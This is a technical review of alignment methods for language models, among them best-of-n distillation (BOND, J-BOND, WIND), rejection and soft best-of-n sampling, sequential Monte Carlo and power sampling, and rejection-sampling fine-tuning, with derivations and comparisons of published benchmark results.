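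The first experiment trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Each method ran about 32 times with different regularisation strengths. A run is on the frontier if no other run had both a better score and a lower KL divergence from the reference model. The table gives each method's share of the frontier runs.

| | Frontier of win rate and KL | Frontier of average reward and KL |
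|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with the original reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-n sampling itself did better than all four. These shares show which method was most often ahead at a given KL, but not by how much.

The second experiment used a Pythia-2.8B model to summarise Reddit posts, with n = 100, and a larger reward model scored the results. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, which concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. At 0.75 and 1, the two had similar win rates. Each method ran at only one regularisation strength, so this comparison is not at matched KL.

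BoNBoN performed much worse at the higher temperatures, with rewards close to or below those of the untrained model. This is hard to reconcile with the good results Gui and colleagues got from a model of the same size on much the same task. Neither experiment is conclusive, because each team was comparing its own method with a rival's.

### BOND combines the two divergences

BOND (best-of-n distillation), the method of Sessa and colleagues, balances the weaknesses of the forward and reverse KL by minimising a weighted sum of the two, known as the Jeffreys divergence:

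(1 − w) KL(π_n || π) + w KL(π || π_n)

BOND reduces the first term by drawing n responses from the reference model and doing supervised fine-tuning on the best one. It reduces the second by following the policy gradient above, estimating log F from a sample of reference responses.

Sessa and colleagues tested the mixture on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They trained T5, an older Google language model, using a reward model that checked whether the article supported the summary. They estimated quantiles from 16 draws per prompt and tried n = 4, 8 and 16. Weighting the two divergences equally (w = 0.5) reduced both divergences from the best-of-n distribution, whereas minimising one alone left the other higher. The equal mixture also raised the average log quantile about as much as the reverse KL did, and more than the forward KL did.

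They also trained a second language model to predict quantiles directly, using one reference response per prompt at each step. At n = 8, this worked about as well as using the 16 draws. Unlike counting samples, a learned predictor can apply what it learns from one prompt to others.

### Why repeated rounds compound

A large n makes distillation harder. Each winning sample for the forward KL takes n draws, and errors in the quantile F matter more because the target is proportional to F^(n−1). At n = 16, overestimating F by 5% doubles a response's weight in the target. BOND can avoid this by distilling a small n repeatedly. Each round imitates best-of-n sampling from an "anchor", which is first the reference model and later the model trained so far.

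The effective n grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If a reference response scores no higher than some value with probability F, the best of n does so with probability F^n. If n draws now come from this improved distribution, the best of them stays at or below the value with probability

(F^n)^n = F^(n²)

This is the distribution function for best-of-n² from the original model. After m rounds, the exponent is n^m. With n = 2, ten rounds imitate best-of-1,024 and twenty imitate best-of-1,048,576, although each round compares only two responses. If repeated responses are rare, the KL divergence from the reference model is 5.9 nats after ten rounds and 12.9 after twenty, so each of the last ten rounds adds about 0.69 nats.

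The calculation assumes that the model copies best-of-n perfectly in each round. In practice, any errors carry over into the next round because they become part of the anchor.

On XSum, Sessa and colleagues compared single distillations of n = 4, 8 and 16 to repeated rounds of n = 2 or n = 4, in which the anchor was replaced every 1,000 training steps. Reward levelled off in the single distillations, earliest for the smallest n, but kept rising with repeated rounds. At a given KL divergence from the reference model, both approaches had essentially the same log quantile. Repeated rounds therefore make a large n practical and remove the need to choose it in advance, but they don't improve the trade-off between log quantile and KL divergence.

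The recursion has no built-in stopping point. As the exponent grows, F^(n^m) tends to zero for every reward below the maximum, and the model ends up giving only the highest-reward responses. A slow-moving anchor delays this, and so does an extra KL penalty towards the anchor, which Sessa and colleagues also tried. But the penalty sets no final limit because the anchor keeps moving, so in practice the developer has to decide when to end training.

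A firmer restraint is to mix the reference model back in after every round. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, analyse a version in which the next model is a weighted geometric mean of the best-of-n distribution, the current model and the reference model. They prove that, with suitable weights, the rounds converge to the solution of a problem with a KL penalty of strength β. We can work out how strong this restraint is when repeats are rare. If the current model matches best-of-c, the next one matches best-of-c′, where

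c′ = [ (1 + η) c + βη ] / (1 + βη)

and η is a step size. (A fractional c means the distribution function F^c.) When β is greater than 1, c settles at β/(β − 1), which is 11 for β = 1.1. When β is 1 or less, c grows without limit despite the mixing. The reward here is a log quantile relative to the current model, so as the model improves, each response has to beat stronger competition, and the incentive to improve never weakens.

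### J-BOND in practice

J-BOND, the practical version of the algorithm, uses n = 2. For each prompt, it draws two responses from the anchor and one from the model in training. It fine-tunes on the better anchor response to reduce the forward KL. Two samples are too few to estimate a quantile for the reverse KL, so J-BOND replaces log F with −log 16 (about −2.77) if the model's response scores below both anchor responses, and with 0 otherwise.

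A median response scores below both anchors a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, which equals log F at the median. For the worst responses, J-BOND's penalty is much milder than log F. The average reward at the 1st percentile is −2.7, compared with −4.6 for log F, so it loses some of the strong penalty on very bad responses that distinguishes best-of-n.

At each training step, the anchor's weights move 2% of the way towards those of the current model. In a test on Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model, this raised reward as much as replacing the anchor every 50 steps did, with a much smaller KL divergence from the reference model.

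Sessa and colleagues then compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm without PPO's clipping or value model. They trained Gemma 7B on conversational prompts with a large reward model, and ran REINFORCE with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. J-BOND had a higher reward at a given KL divergence than all four REINFORCE runs, but the paper shows this only as curves and doesn't give numbers for the size of the gap. J-BOND's KL rose steadily during training, which is consistent with the calculation for compounding.

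They also tested the trained models on other tasks. The first three rows of the table show how Google's Gemini model rated responses against those of another chatbot, from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better). The remaining rows show the percentage of correct answers.

| | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
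| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

J-BOND scored higher in every row of the table, and Sessa and colleagues call its advantage consistent and significant. But most of the gaps are small, and the table has no error bars. Sessa and colleagues also chose the best of several checkpoints for each method. The gain of almost nine points on GSM8K is the most impressive result, since guessing would already score 25% on GPQA's four-option questions.

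J-BOND also had a better trade-off between reward and KL than variational best-of-n, with n between 4 and 512. Sessa and colleagues considered variational best-of-n's usual quantile estimates impractical for millions of prompts, so they used J-BOND's two-sample rule instead. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the original method performs on a smaller set of prompts.

### WIND and the win-rate game

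Yang, Mei and colleagues interpret repeated best-of-n as a game in which two players each choose a distribution over responses. A player's payoff is the average logarithm of the chance that its response scores at least as high as the opponent's, minus β times the KL divergence of its distribution from the reference model. Each round of distillation improves the model against a fixed opponent, called the anchor. The process settles when the model is the best reply to itself. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

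The logarithm makes this game hard to solve from samples, for the same reason that it biases the quantile estimates in variational best-of-n. WIND (win rate dominance) removes the logarithm, so the payoff is the plain win rate, still with KL penalties. One comparison between two sampled responses gives an unbiased estimate of the win rate. The new game also has a unique equilibrium for every positive β. When β is zero, no other distribution beats the equilibrium more than half the time.

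Yang, Mei and colleagues prove that the two games' solutions converge as β approaches zero. Their bound on the difference is useful only when β is far below the reference model's probability of producing one of the highest-reward responses. For long text this probability is tiny, so the bound gives no practical guarantee. In a simulation with 100 equally likely responses, the solutions were very close at the smallest β tried, 0.01, although the bound gives no guarantee there either. At ordinary values of β, the solutions can differ greatly. In the win-rate game, a response's probability relative to the reference model can be at most exp(1/β) times another's, but repeated best-of-n has no such cap. WIND is therefore better understood as a method related to repeated best-of-n than as a faster way to train the same model.

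Each round of WIND samples two responses to each prompt from the current model, and a judge picks the better one. Up to a constant, the target for the first response's log probability is a weighted average of its log probabilities under the current and reference models, plus a bonus if it won. The model learns these targets by minimising the squared error, without a policy gradient.

WIND's claimed speed-up comes mainly from drawing fewer samples. SPPO (self-play preference optimisation), a similar earlier method, draws several responses per prompt to estimate the win rate of each. WIND uses least squares, which averages out the noise across the whole training set, so it needs only one opponent per response. The original J-BOND draws only three responses per prompt, so WIND can reduce the number of draws by at most a third compared with that method. Yang, Mei and colleagues show the shorter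 run times in a chart but don't give an overall speed-up factor.

They also prove that an idealised version of WIND approaches its solution at a geometric rate. With β = 0.1 and the largest step size the theorem allows, the bound on the remaining KL divergence halves about every 70 rounds. The language-model experiment ran for three rounds, so the theorem is little help in judging how close the trained model came to the equilibrium.

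That experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used 20,000 prompts per round. The table gives the results after the third round.

| | GSM8K | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU (general knowledge) | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 74.9 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 7.91 |
| A variant of J-BOND | 76.1 | 77.4 | 65.8 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.2 | 79.3 | 65.9 | 8.20 |

WIND's scores rose or held steady from round to round on all four benchmarks, while the other two methods' MT-Bench scores fell. The differences on MMLU were negligible. Yang, Mei and colleagues did not report reward or win rate at matched KL, so the results do not show whether WIND gets more reward for the same drift from the reference model.

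### BOND in released Gemma models

Google has used BOND in several generations of open-weight models. In their 2024 preprint, Sessa and colleagues report that the company used J-BOND to fine-tune the 2B and 7B versions of Gemma 1.1, the 2B and 9B versions of RecurrentGemma, and the programming model CodeGemma 1.1.

The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning phase based on improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of several trained language models. The rewards came from human feedback, running code and checking answers to mathematics problems. The same recipe included distillation from a larger model. The description of this phase does not explain how Google improved BOND or what value of n it used.

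Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0% on MATH, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 2 27B, but Google changed much else between the two. The report's ablations, which vary one component at a time, cover architecture, pre-training and vision, so they don't measure how much BOND contributed. Gemma 3 is good evidence that BOND works in a production pipeline, but not that it outperforms PPO or GRPO there. Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* (2026) now features Gemma 4, but we can't tell from the Gemma 3 recipe whether Google used BOND for the newer model.

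## How can one sample the target directly, and what does it cost?

Some procedures sample from the KL-regularised target for the original reward, either exactly or with an error that shrinks with more computation. Best-of-n and models distilled from it usually only approximate this target. The number of draws needed to sample from the target itself can grow exponentially with its distance from the reference model.

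### Rejection sampling

Let r_max be the highest reward that any response to the prompt can get. Rejection sampling draws a response y from the reference model and accepts it with probability

exp( (r(x, y) − r_max) / β )

The procedure always accepts a response with the maximum reward, and the chance of acceptance falls by a factor of e for each β that the reward is below the maximum. It draws responses until it accepts one, then returns that response.

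The chance of drawing y and then accepting it is π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), multiplied by a constant that is the same for every response. Accepted responses therefore follow the target exactly, and nobody has to compute the normalising constant Z(x). But Z(x) does determine the cost. A single draw passes with probability Z(x) exp(−r_max/β), so the expected number of draws is

exp( r_max/β ) / Z(x)

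This is also the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any response.

With a yes/no reward, the expected number of draws is the target's accuracy divided by the reference model's accuracy. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference model's responses is correct. A target that is correct half the time then has exp(1/β) = 999, or β of about 0.145. Rejection sampling accepts every correct response and one in 999 wrong ones, which are about equally common, so one draw in 500 passes. A target that is correct 90% of the time takes 900 draws on average, and the filtered model takes 1,000. About 5% of accepted samples take more than three times the average number of draws.

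The method assumes that the developer knows r_max, the maximum reward. This is 1 for a checker, but a learned reward model often has no known maximum. If the developer guesses too high, the samples are still exact but require more draws. With β = 0.1, a guess that is 0.5 too high multiplies the number of draws by 148. If the guess is too low, every response with a reward above the guess is accepted with probability 1, and the samples follow the target for a reward capped at the guess.

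Rejection sampling also depends on coverage. Poor coverage doesn't make its answers worse, but it can make the wait for one impractical.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n responses from the reference model, with n fixed in advance, and returns one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Statisticians call this importance resampling. It needs neither r_max nor Z(x). It becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero, and ordinary sampling from the reference model as β becomes very large.

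Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prove in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* that, for a fixed β and a bounded reward, the output distribution tends to the KL-regularised target as n grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the KL divergence from the target to the output distribution is at most log(1 + V/n), where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference model divided by the square of its mean. This bound shrinks like 1/n, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general.

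V can be very large when β is small. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats with 14 draws at β = 0.5, 132 draws at β = 0.25, and about 55,000 draws at β = 0.1.

A related bound limits how far the average reward of soft best-of-n falls below the target's. The relative shortfall is at most (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n), where N is the average number of draws rejection sampling takes. In the example with one correct response in 1,000 and a target that is correct half the time, N is 500. With 500 draws, soft best-of-n is correct 28% of the time, a relative shortfall of 45%, compared with a bound of 50%. It is correct 37% of the time with 1,000 draws and 49% with 10,000.

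Soft best-of-n always returns an answer, so its output doesn't show when n was too small. In the same example, 61% of batches of 500 contain no correct response. All the weights in such a batch are equal, as they would be if the reference model matched the target perfectly.

### Why the cost is exponential in the KL divergence

A more general result comes from Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. They ask how many draws from one distribution it takes to estimate averages under another by reweighting. The answer is roughly

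exp( KL(target || π_ref) )

Finding a typical response from the target takes about exp(KL) draws from the reference model, where KL is the target's divergence from the reference model in nats. This is about 150 draws at 5 nats and about 22,000 at 10 nats. A typical response from the target is about exp(KL) times as likely under the target as under the reference model, so together these responses have a probability of about exp(−KL) under the reference model.

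The estimate fails with far fewer draws than the threshold and succeeds with far more. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the theorem to rare events, notes that too few draws systematically make the estimate too low, because the sample is missing the responses that carry most of the weight. Above the threshold, the guarantee improves slowly, since its error term shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the number of draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make their error bounds tight, so actual errors may fall faster.

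The rule holds only if the logarithm of target(y)/π_ref(y) is close to its average, the KL divergence, for most responses from the target. The filtered model meets this condition exactly because the ratio is the same for every correct response. If one response in 1,000 is correct, the divergence is 6.9 nats and the rule gives 1,000 draws. The target that is correct half the time doesn't meet the condition, because its log ratio is 6.2 for correct responses and −0.7 for wrong ones, both far from the average of 2.76 nats. The rule gives 16 draws for this target, but soft best-of-16 is correct only 1.6% of the time.

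Normally distributed rewards fall between these cases. At 10 nats, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 4.5 nats, so the estimate of 22,000 draws could be too high or too low by a factor of nearly 100. Rejection sampling doesn't work for this target because normal rewards have no maximum. Where a maximum exists, rejection sampling takes at least exp(KL) draws on average, because the number of draws depends on the largest ratio rather than a typical one.

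### Rejection sampling for training data

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses rejection sampling to prepare training data. Its method, RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimisation), draws 64 candidate responses to each training prompt from the reference model and scores them with a reward model. It estimates r_max as the highest score among the remaining candidates, and accepts a candidate with score r with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). It removes accepted candidates from the pool and continues until it has accepted eight.

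With a very large β, RSO accepts every candidate it considers, so the eight it keeps are a random selection. As β approaches zero, it keeps only the eight highest-scoring candidates. Many RLHF papers call this top-k selection "rejection sampling", although it does not sample from a target with positive β. Liu and colleagues recommend a small β when the reward model is reliable and a larger one when it is not. They tried 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for summarisation, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate according to the reward model used in training.

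RSO samples the target exactly only in the limit of infinitely many candidates. When it keeps eight of 64 candidates, a response can become at most eight times as common as it was before selection, so the KL divergence of the selected responses from the distribution that produced the candidates is at most log 8, or about 2.1 nats. That distribution also differs from the reference model's full distribution, because Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

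The eight responses form four pairs, and the reward model labels the better response in each. The language model then trains on the pairs with a preference loss, either DPO's logistic loss or a hinge loss. The logistic loss decreases as the model raises the better response's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the worse one's. The hinge loss falls to zero once the gap is wide enough. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), an earlier method, uses a hinge loss on pairs drawn from the reference model. Liu and colleagues argue that pairs drawn from near the target give a better estimate of the target than pairs from other models.

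They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. The table's first two columns show win rates against the datasets' own responses, as judged by Google's PaLM 2-L. The last two show how often human raters chose each model's response as the best of three.

| | Summaries, win rate | Dialogue, win rate | Summaries, human choice | Dialogue, human choice |
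|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on existing human comparisons | 67.7% | 24.0% | 21% | 15% |
| DPO's loss, pairs from the reference model | 69.0% | 39.6% | 10% | 22% |
| RSO with DPO's loss | 71.9% | 41.0% | 48% | 31% |
| SLiC | 67.3% | 30.7% | not tested | not tested |

RSO did best in every column, but the rejection step accounts for only part of its lead over DPO. On dialogue, most of the gain in win rate came from drawing new responses and labelling them with a reward model. Rejection sampling added 1.4 points on dialogue and 2.9 on summaries. Training on all 64 candidates, with a knockout tournament to form the pairs, gave 71.1% on summaries, almost as good as RSO. The benefit of rejection sampling was larger in the human ratings than in the automatic ones. The comparison did not include PPO.

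### Steering a response while generating it

Rejection sampling and soft best-of-n score only complete responses, so they generate a response in full even if it goes wrong in the first line. Suppose a correct answer has three steps of equal length and the reference model gets each one right one time in ten. On average, rejection sampling needs 1,000 complete responses to find a correct one. A procedure that could check each step before continuing would need an average of ten attempts per step, which is as much text as ten complete responses.

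Sequential Monte Carlo generates K partial responses, called particles, in parallel. At intervals it gives each particle a weight, then draws K new particles from the old ones with probability proportional to weight. This tends to duplicate promising particles and drop poor ones. The weights have to be estimates of how well each particle will turn out, since the reward is available only once a response is complete.

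Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to make this estimate. The ideal look-ahead function, or "twist", is

ψ(beginning) = the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing it

For the filtered model, ψ is the chance that the reference model will finish correctly from the text so far. The target's probability for the next token is the reference model's probability multiplied by ψ after the token and divided by ψ before it. If two tokens are equally likely under the reference model, but one leads to a correct answer 3% of the time and the other 1%, the filtered model chooses the first three times as often as the second. With a perfect ψ, a single particle would sample the target exactly.

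The algorithm corrects for errors in the learned twists by weighting each particle by the ratio of its new twist value to its old one, and by using the true exp(r/β) instead of a twist at the last step. The final target is therefore correct however poor the twists are, but poor twists make the weights uneven, so the algorithm needs more particles. Zhao and colleagues also use the twists to choose tokens, which needs fewer particles than drawing tokens from the reference model and relying on selection alone.

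Each answer takes about as much computation as generating K responses, plus the look-ahead calculations, and the developer must first train the twists for that reward. Zhao and colleagues found the method effective for eliciting undesirable outputs (useful for safety testing), writing reviews with a chosen sentiment, and filling in missing text.

### Markov-chain sampling

A Markov-chain sampler starts with a complete response and revises it repeatedly. The usual algorithm, Metropolis–Hastings, picks a random position and regenerates everything after it. If the new ending comes from the reference model and the choice of position is equally likely in both directions, the sampler accepts the revision with probability

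min( 1, exp( (r_new − r_old) / β ) )

Otherwise it keeps the current response. Z cancels from this ratio of target probabilities, and r_max is also unnecessary because the new response is compared with the current one rather than with the ceiling used in rejection sampling.

After enough steps, the current response follows the target distribution, but the number of steps needed is hard to know in advance and can grow exponentially with response length. Revision saves computation only when the beginning of a response is worth keeping. If every revision must restart from the first token and one response in 1,000 is correct, the chain needs about 1,000 attempts to find a correct one.

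### Sampling from a sharpened base model

Much of the recent work on these samplers uses no outside reward. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from the power distribution, which is proportional to π_ref(y|x)^α with α greater than 1. This is the KL-regularised target when the reward is log π_ref(y|x) and β = 1/(α − 1). It favours responses that are already likely under π_ref, so it can improve reasoning if likely responses tend to be correct, but it adds no information about what people want.

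Lowering the sampling temperature gives a different distribution from the power distribution, because it raises each token's probability to a power and rescales, instead of doing this to the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose one possible response starts with token a and has probability 0.4, and three start with token b and have probability 0.2 each. At α = 2, the power distribution gives a a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and b a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so a comes first 57% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1/2 gives them weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so a comes first only 31% of the time. The weight for b is higher here because its total probability is squared before it is split among the three responses.

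Karan and Du build each response in blocks of 192 tokens and run ten Metropolis–Hastings steps after adding each block, with α = 4. They estimate that generating an answer of average length this way takes 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 model, from 49.6% to 74.8%. GRPO training on similar problems reached 78.5%. Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0% with almost no extra computation, so the Metropolis–Hastings steps added less than six percentage points to that.

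A chain is slow because its steps have to run one after another. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chain with 64 particles that run in parallel. Each particle chooses tokens at temperature 1/α and gains weight when the model is confident about its next token. The paper compares this method with Metropolis–Hastings and with *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which generates possible continuations to estimate how each choice will turn out. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500.

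| | Accuracy | Time per answer, relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 1.24 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6% | 28.3 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 70.8% | 2.5 to 3.5 (as its developers reported) |
| Power-SMC | 71.5% | 1.61 |

Running the particles in parallel shortens the wait, but Power-SMC still generates about as much text as 64 responses for each answer. GRPO reached 74.0% on this test while generating one response per answer.

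Azizi and colleagues also report that Power-SMC scored 78.1% on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 56.1% for GRPO. This lead is doubtful because the GRPO score may come from a stricter way of marking the programs. Karan and Du reported the same 56.1% for GRPO, but they measured 32.9% for ordinary sampling from the base model, where Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0%.

Other papers try to improve the chain itself. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampler and considers several revisions at each step. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs one chain with a low α, which explores freely, and another with a high α, and swaps responses between them. *PreSTO* (2026) aims to speed up the chain by preparing possible revisions in advance.

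### Do these samplers reach their target?

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that power samplers do not sample the target distribution with practical amounts of compute. In a test of Power-SMC with 64 particles, the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread, fell to about eight within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, the particles had only six distinct beginnings among them. Changing α should have shifted the probabilities of the final responses, but it hardly affected them. At high α, the Metropolis–Hastings chain mostly accepted revisions that raised the probability and then got stuck.

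Talwar and colleagues then tried two simpler selection methods. In the first, ordinary best-of-n, they drew responses at low temperature and kept the one with the highest average log probability per token. In the second, they generated 16 responses together and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable partial responses and copied them. They also used a policy gradient to train a model to match the power distribution. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

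| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Best-of-n | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-16 with copying | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Trained to match the target | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Azizi and colleagues had reported that Power-SMC beat best-of-64 on Qwen2.5-7B, by 71.5% to 67.0%. In the new results, plain best-of-n also falls short on that model, but copying good beginnings closes nearly all of the gap without trying to sample the power distribution. The evidence for copying is weaker on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, where best-of-16 with copying scored 1.5 to 3.2 points below Power-SMC on all three models. Plain best-of-n scored slightly higher than Power-SMC on GPQA.

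The trained model came closer to the power distribution than the samplers did, but this helped only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model collapsed into very short responses. The probability of a short response is a product of fewer token probabilities, so it is often higher, and the power distribution gives such responses more weight. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers avoid this collapse because they fail to reach their target.

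## What does fine-tuning on the best samples optimise?

The simplest way to build selection into a model's weights is to train on the selected samples. The developer draws several responses to each prompt, scores them and fine-tunes the model on the best. Fine-tuning on these responses uses the ordinary next-token loss, which raises the log probability of each of their tokens. The fine-tuned model can then generate the samples for another round. Most papers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Lambert considers it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training. He reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

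### Four versions of the loop

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) taught GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to reason before answering. The model wrote one chain of reasoning per question by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. They kept the reasoning if the final answer was right, fine-tuned the original model on it, and had the new model try the questions again. A question that the model gets wrong adds nothing to the training data, so the loop stalls when the model stops solving new ones. For questions it got wrong, they therefore showed the model the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. STaR scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

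*RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to human preferences. It draws K responses to each prompt, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the current model, rather than the original, on those responses.

Meta used the same selection rule for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company used only this method until the fourth of five versions, then added PPO on top. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on its selected responses. The third version learned only from samples of the second and got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data and reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures.

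In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified ReST (reinforced self-training), an earlier method that keeps responses above a reward threshold and raises the threshold over time. Their version, ReST-EM, uses a yes/no checker, so it has no threshold to set, and it restarts from the base model in every round. When they continued from the previous round's weights instead, as ReST does, they got similar results on the programming problems used for training but much worse results on a different programming test.

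| | Responses drawn per prompt | Responses kept | Model fine-tuned in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, and another with a hint if the first is wrong | Those with the right final answer | Original |
| RAFT | K | The highest-scoring one | Current |
| ReST-EM | 32 (mathematics) or 64 (programming) | Up to 10 correct ones | Original |
| Llama 2 | K | The highest-scoring one, later with the best from earlier rounds | Original |

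### One round fits the distribution of selected samples

Suppose the samples come from a distribution q(y|x) and each has a weight w(x, y), which is 1 for a response the developer keeps and 0 for one the developer discards. Fine-tuning minimises the average of −w log π(y|x). Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that for each prompt

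E_q[ −w(x, y) log π(y|x) ] = w̄(x) KL(selected || π) + constant

where w̄(x) is the average weight and

selected(y|x) = q(y|x) w(x, y) / w̄(x)

The average of w log π over q is w̄ times the average of log π over the selected distribution. The average of −log π over any distribution is the forward KL from that distribution to π plus the distribution's entropy, which training can't change. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the selected distribution exactly.

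If q is the reference model and the developer keeps every correct response, the selected distribution is the filtered model, and w̄(x) is A, the reference model's accuracy on that prompt. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) likewise interpret the filtering in STaR and RAFT as constructing an approximate target that fine-tuning then fits by forward KL.

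Small changes to how responses are sampled or selected change the target. Keeping the best of n responses makes the best-of-n distribution the target. If the developer keeps one response even when all n are wrong, a perfectly fitted model still gives some wrong responses. STaR's greedy decoding gives at most one response per question without a hint, so its target has no variety among responses to the same question. ReST-EM samples at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 most likely tokens, so its target is a filtered version of a sharper distribution than the original model's.

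Shu and colleagues instead aim for the KL-regularised target. They weight every reference sample, right or wrong, by exp(r/β)/Z, with Z estimated from the same batch. Qwen3-8B scored 90.7% on GSM8K and 62.0% on MATH when trained with these weights, against 89.2% and 58.4% when trained with the reward itself as the weight. Shu and colleagues attribute the gain to the better target, but dividing by Z also gives every prompt the same total weight, whereas reward weights give more to prompts that the model already solves often. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and each score comes from a single run.

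### Repeated rounds as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues interpret the repeated loop as expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Let f(r) be the probability that a response with reward r is acceptable. The aim is to raise the log probability that the model's response is acceptable, and for any distribution s over responses this satisfies

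log P(acceptable) ≥ E_s[ log f(r) ] − KL(s || π)

The expectation step chooses the s that makes the two sides equal, which is the current model's distribution multiplied by f(r) and rescaled. Sampling and filtering draw from this distribution. The maximisation step holds s fixed and reduces KL(s || π) by fine-tuning. The right-hand side starts equal to the left and then rises, so a round with exact steps cannot lower the probability of an acceptable response.

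The KL term in this objective pulls the model towards the latest selected samples, and no term penalises drift from the reference model. The basic loop uses the reference model only as its starting point. RAFT can optionally penalise drift by subtracting β log(π/π_ref) from each reward before ranking.

The EM reading also clarifies how fine-tuning relates to policy gradients. Zelikman and colleagues point out that rewarding correct responses with 1 and wrong ones with 0 removes the wrong ones from the policy gradient, just as a filter does. If the samples come from the current model, the first step of fine-tuning on all the correct ones is therefore a policy-gradient step without a baseline. After that step, a policy-gradient method soon draws new samples, while fine-tuning keeps moving the model towards the distribution of the old correct ones.

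### What repetition does under perfect fitting

Suppose every round has unlimited samples and the model fits them perfectly. With a yes/no filter, the first round produces the filtered model. All of its responses pass the filter, so later rounds change nothing.

A graded reward has no such early stopping point. If each sample's weight is its reward r, which can't be negative, every round multiplies the distribution by r, and after m rounds

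π_m(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) r(x, y)^m

This is the KL-regularised target for the reward log r, with β = 1/m. Shu and colleagues prove that if the weight is exp(r/β) instead, m rounds lead to the target for the original reward r, with β/m in place of β. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) proves convergence for weighting by r in reinforcement learning more generally.

Keeping the best of n sharpens the distribution much faster, because m rounds train the model to imitate best-of-n^m, as in repeated BOND. The table shows the probability of the best response in the five-response example, where the rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and the filter accepts the first three responses.

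| Rounds | Yes/no filter | Weighting by reward | Keeping the best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

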